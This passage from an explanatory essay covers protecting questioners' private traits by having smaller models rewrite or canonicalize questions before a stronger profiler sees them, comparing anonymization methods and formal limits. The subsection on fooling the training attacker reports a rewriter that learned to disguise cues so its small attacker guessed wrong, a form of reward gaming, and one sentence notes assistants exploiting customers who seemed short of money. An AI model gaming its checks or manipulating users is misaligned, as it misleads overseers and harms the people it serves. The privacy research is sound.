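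Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that hiding a trait from linear readers, which only take weighted sums of the numbers, does not make the output independent of the trait. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier methods failed against readers that combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Their own method resisted these readers better in their tests, but it made what remained somewhat less useful.

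So a stronger model can use hidden cues. A builder also has to worry about readers no more capable than the sanitizer if they can study its output afterwards.

### Removing a cue without detecting it

The premise that a sanitizer removes only the cues it detects is much weaker, because it is true only of detect-and-edit programs. Some recent sanitizers do work this way. In *GRASP* (2026), a language model learns both to infer private traits from a text and to rewrite the text to hide them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a model's internal attention scores to find the words that contribute most to an inference. A cue that such a program doesn't flag will usually survive.

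A shredder, by contrast, can destroy a page without anyone understanding it. This includes a letter in a language that nobody in the office can read, along with any secret in it that only an expert would have found. But the pieces must be too small to put back together.

The mathematical version of this is the data-processing inequality. Let *T* be the trait, *X* the original question, *Z* the text that the sanitizer sends and *G* the profiler's guess. If the sanitizer works only from *X* and the profiler only from *Z*, information about the trait has to pass along the chain T → X → Z → G, and

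I(T; G) ≤ I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

The inequality means that no step can add information about the trait that the previous step lost. If the sanitizer's output does not depend on the trait, then I(T; Z) = 0, and the profiler can guess no better than the base rate. This holds however capable the profiler is, because its ability does not appear in the inequality. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is likewise zero for every class of readers when the text and the trait are independent.

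A very simple sanitizer could look for the words "warfarin" and "grapefruit" and, whenever it finds both, send "Can a patient who has recently started warfarin eat grapefruit?" It can't detect that "of a morning" might suggest where somebody grew up, but the phrase can't affect the output, so no profiler can learn anything from it. The same is true of cues that nobody has discovered yet. A weak program can therefore remove cues that only a strong one could detect, so the argument's conclusion does not follow.

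The protection covers only information that cannot influence the output, and the topic still influences it. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about shades of lipstick from which the editing model had removed every reference to the writer's sex. The profiler correctly guessed "female" from the topic alone. That guess relies on a stereotype, but a correct guess still exposes a questioner who wanted to hide their sex.

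A sanitizer that rewrites every question in a plain style can still reveal the questioner's dialect. Suppose the sanitizer is a small language model instructed to summarize each question neutrally. It might write "in the morning" for people who wrote "of a morning" and "at breakfast" for everyone else. Both phrases look harmless, but the choice between them depends on the dialect, and a profiler that saw enough examples could learn the connection. A sanitizer that picks from a list of fixed forms can leak much less this way, and a limit on the number of bits it can send caps how much can leak.

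The sanitizer's output must also be independent of the trait given any other information the profiler has. In the invented four-row case, a sanitizer could delete "mum" and keep "Cheers", and its output would reveal nothing about night work. But if the profiler already had Monday's question, in which the same person wrote "mum", it could combine the two cues and determine with certainty whether that person works nights.

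### What perfect hiding costs

A sanitizer that always sent the same sentence would hide everything but be useless, so the builder needs to know how much information about the original text the output can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit. If the output reveals nothing about the trait T, it can keep at most H(X | T) of information about the original text X, where H(X | T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known.

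A sanitizer can sometimes hide a trait perfectly and still keep most of the information in a question. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely questions, worth 12 bits, and that British people write half of them and other people write the other half. Someone who knows which group the questioner belongs to still faces 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, which is the most the sanitized text can convey while hiding nationality perfectly. A sanitizer can reach that limit, losing only one bit, by pairing each British question with a non-British one that has the same meaning, such as the "mum" and "mom" versions, and sending the same text for both.

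The pairing works only because both groups ask the same things equally often. When they don't, perfect hiding means sometimes misrepresenting the question. Parikh and colleagues give a bound for this. If the share of yes answers to some question is π₀ in one group and π₁ in the other, then any predictor whose answers have the same distribution in both groups has error rates that satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

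where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two groups. Say that 30 percent of carers' questions are about medicines but only 10 percent of other people's are. If the sanitized text completely hides who is a carer, then anyone using it to tell whether the question is about a medicine will make errors that add up to at least 20 percentage points across the two groups.

Hiding a trait can make a model much worse at its task. Parikh and colleagues altered Dutch census data to widen the difference between the sexes in how often people held high-level jobs. When they then hid sex almost completely from a model that predicted who held such jobs, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Someone building a sanitizer will usually have to accept whatever the topic reveals and concentrate on removing the rest.

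### What the weaker side has in its favor

The profiler has to infer the questioner's traits, but the sanitizer may already know them. If the sanitizer runs on the questioner's own laptop, the questioner can tell it that they are British, work nights and are frightened. It can then look specifically for cues to those traits. It could also plant false cues, as a method called IncogniText does, according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025).

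Using knowledge of the questioner's traits is risky for the sanitizer. A false age could lead to advice that is unsafe for the real patient. Once the sanitizer uses a trait to decide what to send, the output can also depend on that trait directly, so the chain in the data-processing inequality no longer holds. If it made every British questioner sound American and left everyone else alone, a profiler that learned the rule would treat an oddly American question as a sign of a British writer. One remedy is to treat everyone's questions the same way, whatever their traits.

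The sanitizer also acts first, so it decides what the profiler will see, and the profiler can't request the original. But Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier succeeded because it acted last. Acting first therefore helps a sanitizer much more when it destroys information than when it disguises it, because the profiler can keep studying disguised information.

Most important, the sanitizer can discard anything it can't judge. It only has to recognize which details are needed to answer the question, which is often easier than deciding whether "of a morning" is a regional phrase, a sign of age or nothing at all. A weak program can still get this wrong. In the grapefruit message, "after her op" looks like a personal detail, but it matters to the answer because a recent operation affects the risk of bleeding.

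A builder therefore has to decide what happens to the parts of a question that the sanitizer can't judge. The sanitizer can edit the cues it knows and let everything else through, or it can remove everything except what the answer needs. If it edits only known cues and misses one, the answer looks normal and nobody notices the leak. A sanitizer that removes by default may drop something important, but this often makes the answer visibly worse, so the questioner can choose to add the detail back.

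For the grapefruit question, destroying by default is better, provided the builder allows for details such as the operation. It can't work when someone asks whether a letter to their sister sounds too harsh, because the answer depends on the wording. The sanitizer then has to send most of the letter and edit what it can.

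## Finding and rewriting cues with a smaller model

When someone asks whether a letter to their sister sounds too harsh, the sanitizer has to find the phrases that reveal something about the questioner and reword only those. The usual method is adversarial anonymization, introduced by Staab and colleagues, in which one model guesses facts about the questioner and another edits the text to hide them. Both models can be small enough to run on a laptop, and several teams have measured how well their rewriting protects against much larger profilers.

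### Guess, edit and guess again

The method runs in a loop:

1. An attacker model reads the text and guesses each trait on a list, such as age, location and occupation. It also explains which words led to each guess.
2. An editor model receives the text, the guesses and the explanations. It rewrites the revealing words and leaves the rest alone as far as it can.
3. The attacker reads the new version, without the original, and guesses again.
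4. The loop stops when the attacker can no longer guess any trait on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds.

One model can be both attacker and editor if it is given different instructions for each role. On the grapefruit message, a small attacker might guess "British" from "Cheers", "mum" and "surgery", and "shift worker" from "I'm on nights". The editor might then produce, "My mother's just started warfarin after her operation and I'm really worried. Can she still have grapefruit of a morning? I can't call the doctor." If the attacker finds nothing more, the loop stops. "Of a morning" remains because the small model treated it only as a time of day, and so does "really worried", since fear was not on the list.

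The loop evaluates a text by what a reader can still infer from it. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. An editor that deletes only "25" removes half of the revealing phrases, but anyone who knows when the iPhone came out can still work out the writer's age.

They tested the loop on comments from 426 real Reddit profiles, each labeled by people with up to eight traits. GPT-4 guessed 86.7 percent of the traits correctly from the raw comments. After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool had masked names, places and similar details, GPT-4 still guessed 66.3 percent correctly. When GPT-4 acted as both attacker and editor, its accuracy fell to 45.3 percent after three rounds and 41.6 percent after five. Dipper, a model that paraphrases text without targeting specific cues, barely reduced the accuracy and damaged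 the text considerably.

The loop removed precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city for 1.3 percent of the people with a city label, compared with 24.6 percent after Azure's masking. But it still got the country right for 46.1 percent. A sanitizer like this would hide the night worker's home town better than the fact that they are British.

The attacker's explanations helped a lot. Two rounds with them protected the writers better than five rounds in which the researchers simply told GPT-4 to anonymize the text. The final difference was about 10 percentage points.

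Fifty people also rated a sample of rewritten texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave GPT-4's versions 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, and Azure's versions 0.38 and 0.47. But GPT-4's score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

Staab and colleagues tested five Qwen models as rewriters, ranging in size from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as the final judge each time. The larger the rewriter, the better the trade-off between hiding traits and preserving the text.

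Even when GPT-4 was both the sanitizer and the profiler, it could not fully hide people. This is partly because it could still guess from the topic and from stereotypes, and it was less certain of the guesses it got right. A sanitizer as capable as the profiler would therefore still leave a good deal exposed, and only the leakage beyond that should be attributed to using a weaker model.

### False alarms from a small attacker

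*Look Twice before You Leap* ran the loop on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has 685 billion, as the profiler. Llama hid the traits fairly well but ruined the text.

In one comment, a data scientist in a Dublin flat compared a sitting room full of screens to NASA's control centre, described a new chair and desk, and asked for tips on growing plants on a windowsill. Llama's version began, "Ah, yes, the space I'm in now closely resembles a space," and left out the job, the furniture and the windowsill.

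The researchers blame what they call ghost leaks. A small attacker often flags words as revealing a trait when they reveal little or nothing about it, and the editor removes them anyway. The genuine leaks run out after a few rounds but the ghost leaks continue, so further rounds damage the text without hiding much more. Telling the attacker to answer "unknown" when unsure did not solve the problem.

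Their solution, RLAA, adds a third role, an arbitrator. In this role, the same small model reads each claimed leak along with the attacker's reasoning and rates the leak high, medium, low or invalid. The editor acts only on leaks rated high or medium, and the loop stops when there are none. RLAA needs no extra training, and it assumes that a small model is better at checking a specific claim than at producing correct ones.

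The researchers tested this on 525 synthetic conversations. DeepSeek guessed 44.4 percent of the traits from the raw text. The table shows its accuracy on the rewritten text and how much of the meaning survived, where 1 means all of it:

| Rewriter | Accuracy without arbitrator | Accuracy with arbitrator | Meaning without | Meaning with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 19.5% | 21.3% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
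| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23.0% | 25.3% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 685 billion | 20.6% | 20.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The arbitrator doubled how much meaning Llama preserved, while DeepSeek's accuracy as profiler rose by about two points. DeepSeek also edited too much when it was the rewriter, so a larger model alone would not have fixed the excessive editing. With the arbitrator, Llama hid traits almost as well as DeepSeek did, and the main difference was that Llama lost more meaning.

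A second test used 885 real Reddit posts in which people mention a health condition. In this test, the arbitrator improved both results for Llama, lowering the profiler's accuracy from 15.9 to 11.4 percent and raising the score for preserved meaning from 0.54 to 0.69.

The arbitrator can also dismiss genuine leaks. Three people checked a sample of its decisions and found that it had dismissed 4.5 percent of the genuine leaks when it ran on Llama and 14.3 percent when it ran on Qwen. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 genuine leaks for Llama, with one missed, and 21 for Qwen, with three missed. About 40 percent of the suspected leaks it passed on to the editor were still false alarms.

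This check cannot show how many cues the small attacker never reported. People also decided which leaks were genuine, so a cue that only a stronger profiler could use would have counted as a false alarm. The Dublin comment shows how cues can remain after rewriting. The version with the arbitrator reads well and no longer mentions NASA or Dublin, but it still ends with "Cheers!" and spells "centre" the British way.

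RLAA is also slow. On the synthetic conversations, with up to ten rounds, it took more than three minutes per text on a powerful graphics card. A short question would take less time, but a questioner with a worried family member might still not wait.

### Training a small model to rewrite

A builder can also train a small model for the task. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) used GPT-4o to run the loop on comments by invented people, then trained Llama 3 8B on the results. The trained system, SEAL, learned to guess traits, edit text and rate its own edits. In a second stage, it learned from pairs of rewrites to prefer the one that hid more without losing utility. GPT-4o processes only the invented people's comments, so real questioners' text can stay on their devices.

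With GPT-4 as the judge, three rounds of SEAL reduced accuracy on ordinary comments from 62.5 percent to 26.3 percent. The researchers also wrote 500 harder texts that convey traits through the situation and contain few obvious keywords to replace, and accuracy on these fell from 84.6 to 50.5 percent. With GPT-4o's rewrites, accuracy was 43.4 percent on the ordinary comments and 56.8 percent on the harder texts, so the small model eventually hid more than its teacher. But it needed two rounds to catch up on the harder texts, and it preserved less meaning on both sets. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters stopped improving earlier.

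One comment, by a software developer, was "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" Azure left it unchanged, and Dipper replaced "code" with "program". SEAL rewrote it as "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which removes the clue to the writer's job but also loses the joke.

RLAA later trained a model with SEAL's recipe and tested it against DeepSeek. The model hid traits well, with profiling accuracy of 17.9 percent on the synthetic conversations, but its utility score was only 0.46 out of 1. RLAA suggests that SEAL may have learned how to edit from GPT-4o's examples without learning when to stop. However, RLAA was testing a competing method, and on different texts.

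In *AgentStealth*, Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) first had a model compare failed and successful rewrites of the same text and write down general lessons for later attempts. They trained a small model on the resulting examples, then rewarded it when it failed to profile the writer from its own rewrites. They report that this improved anonymization by 12.3 percent and utility by 6.8 percent over earlier methods.

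*GRASP* (August 2026) takes this approach further and reports the lowest accuracy in its tests. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters writes eight versions of each text. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, attacks each version and rates its quality. Training then makes the model more likely to write versions like those that scored above the group's average. The reward is

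reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

privacy = 0.7 × (share of traits with no confident guess) + 0.3 × (1 − attacker's average confidence)

The confidence term rewards the model for lowering the attacker's confidence, even before a trait is fully hidden. Without it, the model learned to leave the text almost unchanged. A version also fails if its utility is below 0.55 or if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the original. The researchers added the length limit because the model had learned to hide traits by producing nearly empty text.

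They used GLM-5, a far more capable model, as the main judge. The table gives its accuracy and the share of meaning preserved for each rewriter. SEAL and GRASP appear at their most private round, and GRASP also at the round with the best balance:

| Rewriter | Accuracy, ordinary texts | Meaning | Accuracy, hard texts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw text) | 62.0% | 1.000 | 78.1% | 1.000 |
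| Qwen3 | 45.4% | 0.873 | 51.7% | 0.811 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.750 | 46.5% | 0.722 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.755 | 45.4% | 0.678 |
| SEAL, most private | 24.4% | 0.474 | 36.9% | 0.449 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.609 | 37.9% | 0.483 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.421 | 33.2% | 0.360 |

GRASP hid more personal information than any of the larger rewriters, but at its most private it lost more than half of the text's meaning. This is unsurprising, since nine tenths of its reward was for privacy. The comparison also favors GRASP more than it appears to. The paper calls the larger models frontier models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the cheaper, faster models in their families in 2025. They also had only instructions, while GRASP had trained on thousands of similar comments.

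One person in the tests had written "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days". The larger models softened the wording but left it clear that money was tight. SEAL rewrote the sentence as "a significant amount of funds is being allocated to a particular area", and GRASP rewrote it as "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live." GRASP's sentence is natural and hides the writer's income, but somebody who wanted help with their rent would get an answer about housing costs in general.

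The overall score in these papers understates such losses. It is the fraction of the profiler's accuracy that the rewriter removed minus the fraction of utility lost. Utility is the average of three ratings, for meaning, readability and the absence of invented facts. A sanitizer that replaced every comment with the same pleasantry could score 0 for meaning and 1 for each of the others, a utility of 0.67. If that cut accuracy on the ordinary texts to 20 percent, its overall score would be about 0.34, higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.29.

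The rating for meaning can also be too strict for questions. The plain version of the grapefruit question leaves out the night shift and the fear, which a judge could count as lost meaning even though the answer would be just as good. These experiments rated rewritten comments, but a builder needs to know whether a rewritten question still gets a useful answer, which a score for preserved meaning doesn't measure.

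### Fooling the attacker used in training

A small rewriter trained against a small attacker may learn to beat that attacker without hiding much from a stronger one. *GRASP* tests this by changing the reward. Normally the rewriter loses points for every confident guess the attacker makes, right or wrong. In the altered version it loses points only for correct guesses, so it can succeed by keeping a cue and rewording it until the attacker guesses wrong.

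The researchers report that the altered rewriter did this, and that GLM-5 guessed more traits from its rewrites than from the normal version's. On the hard texts, GLM-5 guessed 43.0 percent of the traits with the altered rewriter and 37.7 percent with the normal one. On ordinary texts, the figures were 25.2 and 23.4 percent.

The 43.0 and 37.7 percent figures for hard texts come from different rounds, so comparing them makes the result look much stronger than it is. In the second round, the altered version scored 43.0 percent and the normal version scored 43.6 percent, which is slightly worse. In the third round, the altered version scored 39.5 percent and the normal version scored 37.7 percent, a difference of 1.8 points.

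Utility also differed, at 0.835 in the altered version's second round and 0.773 in the normal version's third. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from another round of editing. At the same round, the two versions have nearly equal utility.

The disguising is still plausible, since the researchers say they ran into it while developing the method, and Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifiers recovered information in a similar way. Counting every confident guess is also a sensible precaution that has almost no downside for a builder. But these numbers are not evidence that disguised cues made a large difference, and the safer reward does not help with a cue that never leads the small attacker to a confident guess.

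Another of *GRASP*'s tests suggests that feedback from a small attacker helps little. The trade-off between privacy and utility was practically the same with and without it. Without the feedback, profiling accuracy on ordinary texts was 29.4 percent after one round of editing, with a utility of 0.82. With it, accuracy was 28.1 percent after two rounds, with a utility of 0.80. By contrast, GPT-4's explanations had improved its own editing by about 10 points.

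Kim and colleagues found something similar with SEAL. In one comparison, feedback lowered accuracy on ordinary comments from 49.3 to 46.4 percent but barely changed it on hard texts, from 68.2 to 68.9 percent. A small editor may gain little from the feedback of an equally small attacker because the editor is likely to find the same cues on its own.

### Planting false cues

A sanitizer can also leave some true cues in place and add stronger false ones. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) chooses a wrong value for each trait, such as an age of 45 for a 30-year-old. The editor then rewrites the text as if a 45-year-old had written it, and repeats this until the attacker no longer guesses the true age. More than 80 percent of the test texts needed only one round.

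The researchers compared planting false cues with removing cues, using the same loop and stopping rule. The profiler's accuracy was 36.0 percent after removal and 9.5 percent after planting false cues. Utility fell from 0.990 to 0.926. However, the small model Phi-3-small was both the rewriter and the profiler, and a stronger profiler might have detected more.

The RLAA paper reports a test of the method against a stronger profiling model, DeepSeek. With Llama 3 8B as the rewriter, DeepSeek guessed only 12.3 percent of the traits in the synthetic conversations, the lowest figure for any method tested on that data. However, about 65 percent of the rewritten texts contained new information with no basis in the original.

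False cues can work against a stronger profiler even if the sanitizer misses some true ones. Suppose the writer is British and the sanitizer misses "of a morning", which triples the profiler's odds that the writer is British. The sanitizer also plants "mom" and "the ER", which together divide those odds by 20. The odds then fall to 3/20 of their original value, even though the profiler detected the phrase that the sanitizer missed.

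This protection can weaken as the profiler sees more questions. If a middle-income questioner appears poor on Monday and rich on Thursday, a profiler that knows the sanitizer never plants the true value can rule out both. Frikha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest choosing the planted value at random from all the values, including the true one.

*Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues) argues that misleading a profiler is different from protecting someone's privacy. It starts with a post about having a first baby, which suggests that the writer is in their late twenties. Removing the words "first baby child" makes the profiler's guess uncertain. Adding a mention of college exams leads it to guess with high confidence that the writer is about 21. That guess is wrong, but the profiler may still act on it.

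They therefore measure accuracy and confidence separately, in bits. For questions on one topic,

information gained = H + log₂(accuracy)

confidence gained = H + log₂(average confidence)

where H is −log₂ of the base rate, the share of people asking about that topic who have the most common value of the trait. The researchers then average each measure over all topics. Suppose the base rate is 50 percent, so H is 1 bit. If good hiding leaves the profiler right half of the time and 50 percent confident, it gains 0 bits on both measures. If a false cue leaves it right 10 percent of the time but 80 percent confident, it gains about −2.3 bits of information and 0.7 bits of confidence.

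In the experiment, three models rewrote texts under two sets of instructions, one to hide traits and one to mislead the profiler, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Both kinds of rewriting reduced the profiler's accuracy, and misleading reduced it more. But models told only to hide traits sometimes misled the profiler too. A builder who measures only accuracy would miss this, and the questioner could receive answers meant for somebody else. The profiler reported its own confidence, so the confidence figures are rough.

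A questioner who fears manipulation might benefit from a profiler that is confidently wrong. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, assistants exploited customers less when the customers wrote that money was not an issue. A sanitizer could add that statement to everyone's questions, but the tests did not examine whether this would work for people who are actually short of money. The sanitizer must also not falsify anything the answer depends on, such as the patient's age or medicine.

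### Missed cues or lost meaning

Rewriters that edit more usually hide more and preserve less, so it helps to compare large and small ones at similar utility. On *GRASP*'s ordinary comments, the trained 8B model does not seem to be hurt by its small size. After one round its utility was 0.895, and its published scores imply that the profiler was about 32 percent accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with slightly lower utility, 0.880, and the profiler was more accurate, at 36.5 percent.

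On the hard texts, the larger model did better. After Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote them, the profiler's accuracy was 46.5 percent and utility was 0.896. In the run that *GRASP* used to test the reward, its full model had a similar utility of 0.906 after one round, but GLM-5 still guessed 51.9 percent of the traits. A second round cut that to 43.6 percent but lowered utility to 0.837. So the small model could match Gemini at preserving the text or at hiding traits, but not at both. The differences are only a few points and come from synthetic texts. A larger model with the same training would probably do better than Gemini did.

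Some of the small models' protection may come from careless editing. Without the arbitrator, Llama needlessly deleted harmless details, which slightly lowered DeepSeek's accuracy. Such deletions can remove cues that the small model never noticed. Making the edits more precise would probably reduce this accidental protection.

A better attacker may help less than one would hope. *LLM-Based Adversarial Text Anonymization* (Ebrahimi, 2026) gave its attacker, GPT-4o, four ways of looking for cues. One covered only direct evidence, while the others also covered signs in the writing style. After two rounds of editing, the profiler's top three guesses included the correct value for about 24 to 27 percent of traits, whichever version of the attacker had advised the editor. The editing reduced the direct evidence but left most of the signs in the writing style.

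The editor seems to have identified some of these cues but couldn't remove them by changing a few phrases. That would fit the earlier arithmetic about many faint cues, because writing style runs through the whole text. Ebrahimi's master's thesis used only 100 synthetic profiles and found no statistically significant differences between the attackers, so better detection could still help modestly.

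These systems also mostly hide standard demographic traits, which is a problem for someone who fears manipulation. SEAL and GRASP cover age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. Income is relevant to manipulation, but GRASP barely hid it. GLM-5's accuracy on income fell from 56.1 to 53.6 percent on the ordinary texts. Neither system covers fear. Adding it to GRASP would require new examples and more training, while a loop that runs on instructions alone, like RLAA's, should need only a longer list of traits.

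None of these experiments used a profiler as capable as Fable 5.2, so the published accuracies probably understate what the best current models could infer. The attacker's explanations may be the most useful part of the loop for the letter to the sister. Staab and colleagues suggest showing them to the writer, who can decide whether another round of editing is worthwhile. The writer can restore a necessary sentence and may recognize a revealing detail the small model missed.

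## Rebuilding the question in a fixed form

The answer to the grapefruit question doesn't depend on how the questioner worded it, so a sanitizer can discard the wording. Canonicalization does this by replacing the question with a standard form. The builder lists the content that may pass, such as the drug, the food, how often the patient eats it and whether they have just had an operation. The sanitizer looks for those items, puts them into a new question and discards the rest of the message, including any cues it can't recognize.

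A builder can make the form loose or strict. The table goes from the loosest option to the strictest:

| Method | What the profiler receives | What it still learns | Useful detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free paraphrase | "My mother recently started warfarin after an operation and I'm very worried. Can she still eat grapefruit in the morning? I work nights, so I can't call the doctor." | Nearly everything except the dialect | None |
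| Regeneration from extracted facts | "A patient recently started warfarin after an operation. Can they keep eating grapefruit every morning?" | The patient's treatment and habits, and perhaps some of the questioner's phrasing | That a relative without medical training is asking |
| Slots with a fixed vocabulary | "Drug: warfarin. Started: recently. Recent operation: yes. Food: grapefruit. How often: daily." | Those five values | Anything without a slot, such as the type of operation |
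| Formal query | interaction(warfarin, grapefruit) | The drug and the food | The operation, the recent start and the daily habit |
| Nearest prewritten question | "Which foods should people taking warfarin avoid?" | That somebody is asking about warfarin and food | All of that, and the grapefruit |

In a free paraphrase, a language model reads the whole message and rewords it. In regeneration, one program takes notes on the relevant facts, and another writes a question from the notes without access to the original message.

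With slots, the sanitizer can only pick values from menus. If the menus offer two answers for when the treatment started, two for a recent operation and three for how often the patient eats the food, there are 12 possible questions for each pair of drug and food. A formal query has no place for the operation. A question bank is stricter still, because the sanitizer can only choose among questions written in advance.

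Slots seem the best choice for the night worker. They include the operation and the daily grapefruit, both of which could change the advice, and leave out the fear and the night shifts. With a stricter form, the trusted program could keep the mention of the operation on the device and add a prewritten warning about recent surgery to the answer. It could also look for advice on grapefruit in a general answer about warfarin and food, although that answer might not mention it.

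### Identical questions from different people

Suppose that 500 people ask about warfarin and grapefruit in one month, some in slang, some in formal English and some in a panic. If the sanitizer turns all their messages into the same slot form, the text alone leaves the profiler with an anonymity set of 500. For any trait,

P(trait | form) = share of people with the trait among those whose questions become that form

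If 30 percent of the 500 people work nights, even the most capable profiler that sees only the form can do no better than guess that each person doesn't, which is right 70 percent of the time.

The form can still reveal something about the questioner. If 20 percent of the service's users work nights, but 30 percent of those who send this form do, receiving it raises the profiler's estimate that the questioner works nights from 20 to 30 percent. But the builder can measure this leak by counting who sends each form. The builder can't do this for a sanitizer that edits free text, because almost every text it sends is unique.

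### Rewriting traffic without finding the attack

Network engineers have used the same idea for decades. An intrusion detection system checks the traffic entering an organization for attacks. Traffic travels in small packets, and an attacker can send the same part of a message twice with different contents. Some computers keep the first copy and others keep the second, so the system can't tell what the receiving computer will read. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) gives an example in which four such pairs of packets could spell "root" (the administrator's account name on many computers), "nice" or any mixture of the two.

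Better analysis alone would not solve this, because the result depends on the receiving computer. The researchers' solution is a normalizer, a program that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that only one reading is possible. It does not need to detect whether anyone is attacking. In the example, it replaces the contents of each later copy with those of the first, so both the monitor and the receiving computer read "noct".

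To find out what to rewrite, Handley and colleagues considered the purpose of each field in the packet's header, the block that tells the network how to handle the packet. They found more than 70 useful changes. Some have no drawbacks, such as changing the padding field, which doesn't affect the packet's meaning because computers ignore that field by definition. Other changes interfere with legitimate uses of the network. For example, one field limits how many machines may pass a packet along, and raising the limit removes an ambiguity but breaks traceroute, a common tool for diagnosing network faults. Each organization has to decide whether to accept that loss, much as a sanitizer's builder has to decide whether to keep the operation.

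A normalizer can also block traffic that it can't process, whereas an overloaded monitor misses attacks and the traffic continues. A sanitizer should likewise hold back any message that fits none of its forms and ask the questioner what to do, because forwarding the original would give the profiling model the questioner's own wording.

Active wardens come closer to the sanitizer's task. They target steganography, the hiding of secret messages inside ordinary data. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* studies a warden that works inside a network firewall. The warden aims for what the paper calls Minimal Requisite Fidelity, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) describes as a level of accuracy that users still accept but that destroys hidden messages.

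How well this works depends on the data. Packet headers follow published rules, so a warden can, according to the laboratory, eliminate every hidden channel in them with high assurance. Images have no such rules, and the warden can only remove detail until people would start to notice. A chat message is more like an image, since nobody can list everything its wording might convey, but putting the question into slots makes it more like a header.

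The comparison with wardens is somewhat pessimistic because wardens face opponents who adapt. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes hidden channels that automatically adjust to get past new filters. The cues in a questioner's messages don't adapt, because the questioner isn't trying to smuggle anything out. The profiler can adapt, though, by asking a follow-up question such as "How are you coping?", and the questioner's reply has to go through the same slots.

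### A limit that holds for every reader

A builder can't test a sanitizer against models that don't exist yet, but when the number of possible outputs is small, the builder can prove a limit on what any reader could infer. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this for tables of personal records, with the goal of fairness. An organization simplifies its records before sharing them and wants to guarantee that nobody who uses them can treat two groups very differently, even on purpose.

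The encoder is a program that sorts each record into one of a limited number of cells and replaces it with that cell's standard record. In one small version with six cells, everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science received the same record.

With a fixed set of cells, the best possible reader follows a simple rule. In each cell, it guesses the group whose members are more likely to end up there. If p₀(i) and p₁(i) are the shares of the two groups that land in cell *i*, its accuracy is

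B = ½ × Σ max(p₀(i), p₁(i))

where the sum runs over all the cells. B is a balanced accuracy, meaning the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so random guessing gives 50 percent.

As an invented example, suppose a sanitizer has three forms of question. Forty percent of night workers and 30 percent of day workers ask about warfarin and food, 30 percent of each group ask about side effects, and 30 percent of night workers and 40 percent of day workers ask about a missed dose. Then B = ½ × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.55, so no reader, however capable, could use these forms to tell night workers from day workers with a balanced accuracy above 55 percent.

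B also limits unfair treatment. If a program makes yes-or-no decisions from the records, its rates of "yes" for the two groups can differ by at most 2B − 1, which is 10 percentage points in the example.

In practice, the builder doesn't know the true shares and must estimate them from a sample. Jovanović and colleagues take people the encoder was not trained on and count how many from each group land in each cell. They replace each estimate with a pessimistic upper limit, then add a margin for uncertainty about how common each cell is. The result is a certificate, a limit that holds with 95 percent confidence for any reader.

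They tested this on health records, with age as the trait to protect. With one version of the encoder, a classifier was 79.3 percent accurate on its medical prediction task, and its rates of "yes" differed by 26.2 points between the age groups. The certificate showed that no classifier could produce a difference above 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 more classifiers on the same records, half of them to make the difference as large as possible, and all 24 stayed below the limit. By the formula, this limit also means that no reader of these records could guess the age group with a balanced accuracy above about 70 percent.

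The guarantee had little effect on accuracy in the main experiments, where the best accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of that of a classifier given the full records. But certificates can be too weak to be useful. For five new prediction tasks on the simplified health records, the limits ranged from 12 to 73 points. A limit of 12 means that no reader can do better than 56 percent, which is close to guessing, but a limit of 73 only rules out accuracies above 86.5 percent.

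Limiting the number of cells is also not enough, since an encoder could still sort people by age. Jovanović and colleagues train theirs to keep the groups mixed within each cell. Similarly, the builder of a question bank could give carers and patients the same entry instead of separate entries for "Can I eat grapefruit?" and "Can my mother eat grapefruit?"

To certify a question sanitizer, a builder would need a sample of real questioners with known traits, and future questioners would have to resemble them. The certificate would cover one trait and one question at a time. The sample would also need many people for each form, because the pessimistic limits are loose when the counts are small. A bank with thousands of rarely used entries would therefore be hard to certify.

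### How much of the writer survives a paraphrase

Paraphrasing a question with a language model differs from canonicalization, even if the result looks just as neutral, because the model reads every word of the original and can produce a practically unlimited number of different texts. Without cells to count, a builder has to run experiments to estimate how much a paraphrase reveals about the questioner.

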